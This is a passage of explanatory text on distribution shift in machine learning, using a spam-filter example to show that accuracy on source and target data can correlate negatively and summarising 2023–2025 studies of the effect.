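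The correlation between source and target accuracy can even be negative. Suppose the text of an email indicates the right label 90 per cent of the time at both companies, while the sender's mail provider does so 95 per cent of the time at the first company (the source) and 30 per cent at the second (the target). A filter that uses the provider is then 5 percentage points more accurate on the source than one that uses the text, and 60 points less accurate on the target. Among filters that follow the provider for a random share of emails and the text for the rest, each extra point of accuracy on the source comes with a loss of 12 points on the target.

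In 2023, Damien Teney and colleagues reported such inverse relations on real data, including Camelyon17. They argued that earlier studies had missed these relations partly by comparing too narrow a selection of networks. In 2024, Amartya Sanyal, Yaxi Hu and colleagues showed that noisy labels combined with many irrelevant features can also make the correlation negative, and that larger data sets don't remove the effect and may make it worse. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that the straight line partly reflects which shifts researchers have chosen to test, because many popular benchmarks use shifts that don't make misleading features harmful enough to turn the correlation negative.
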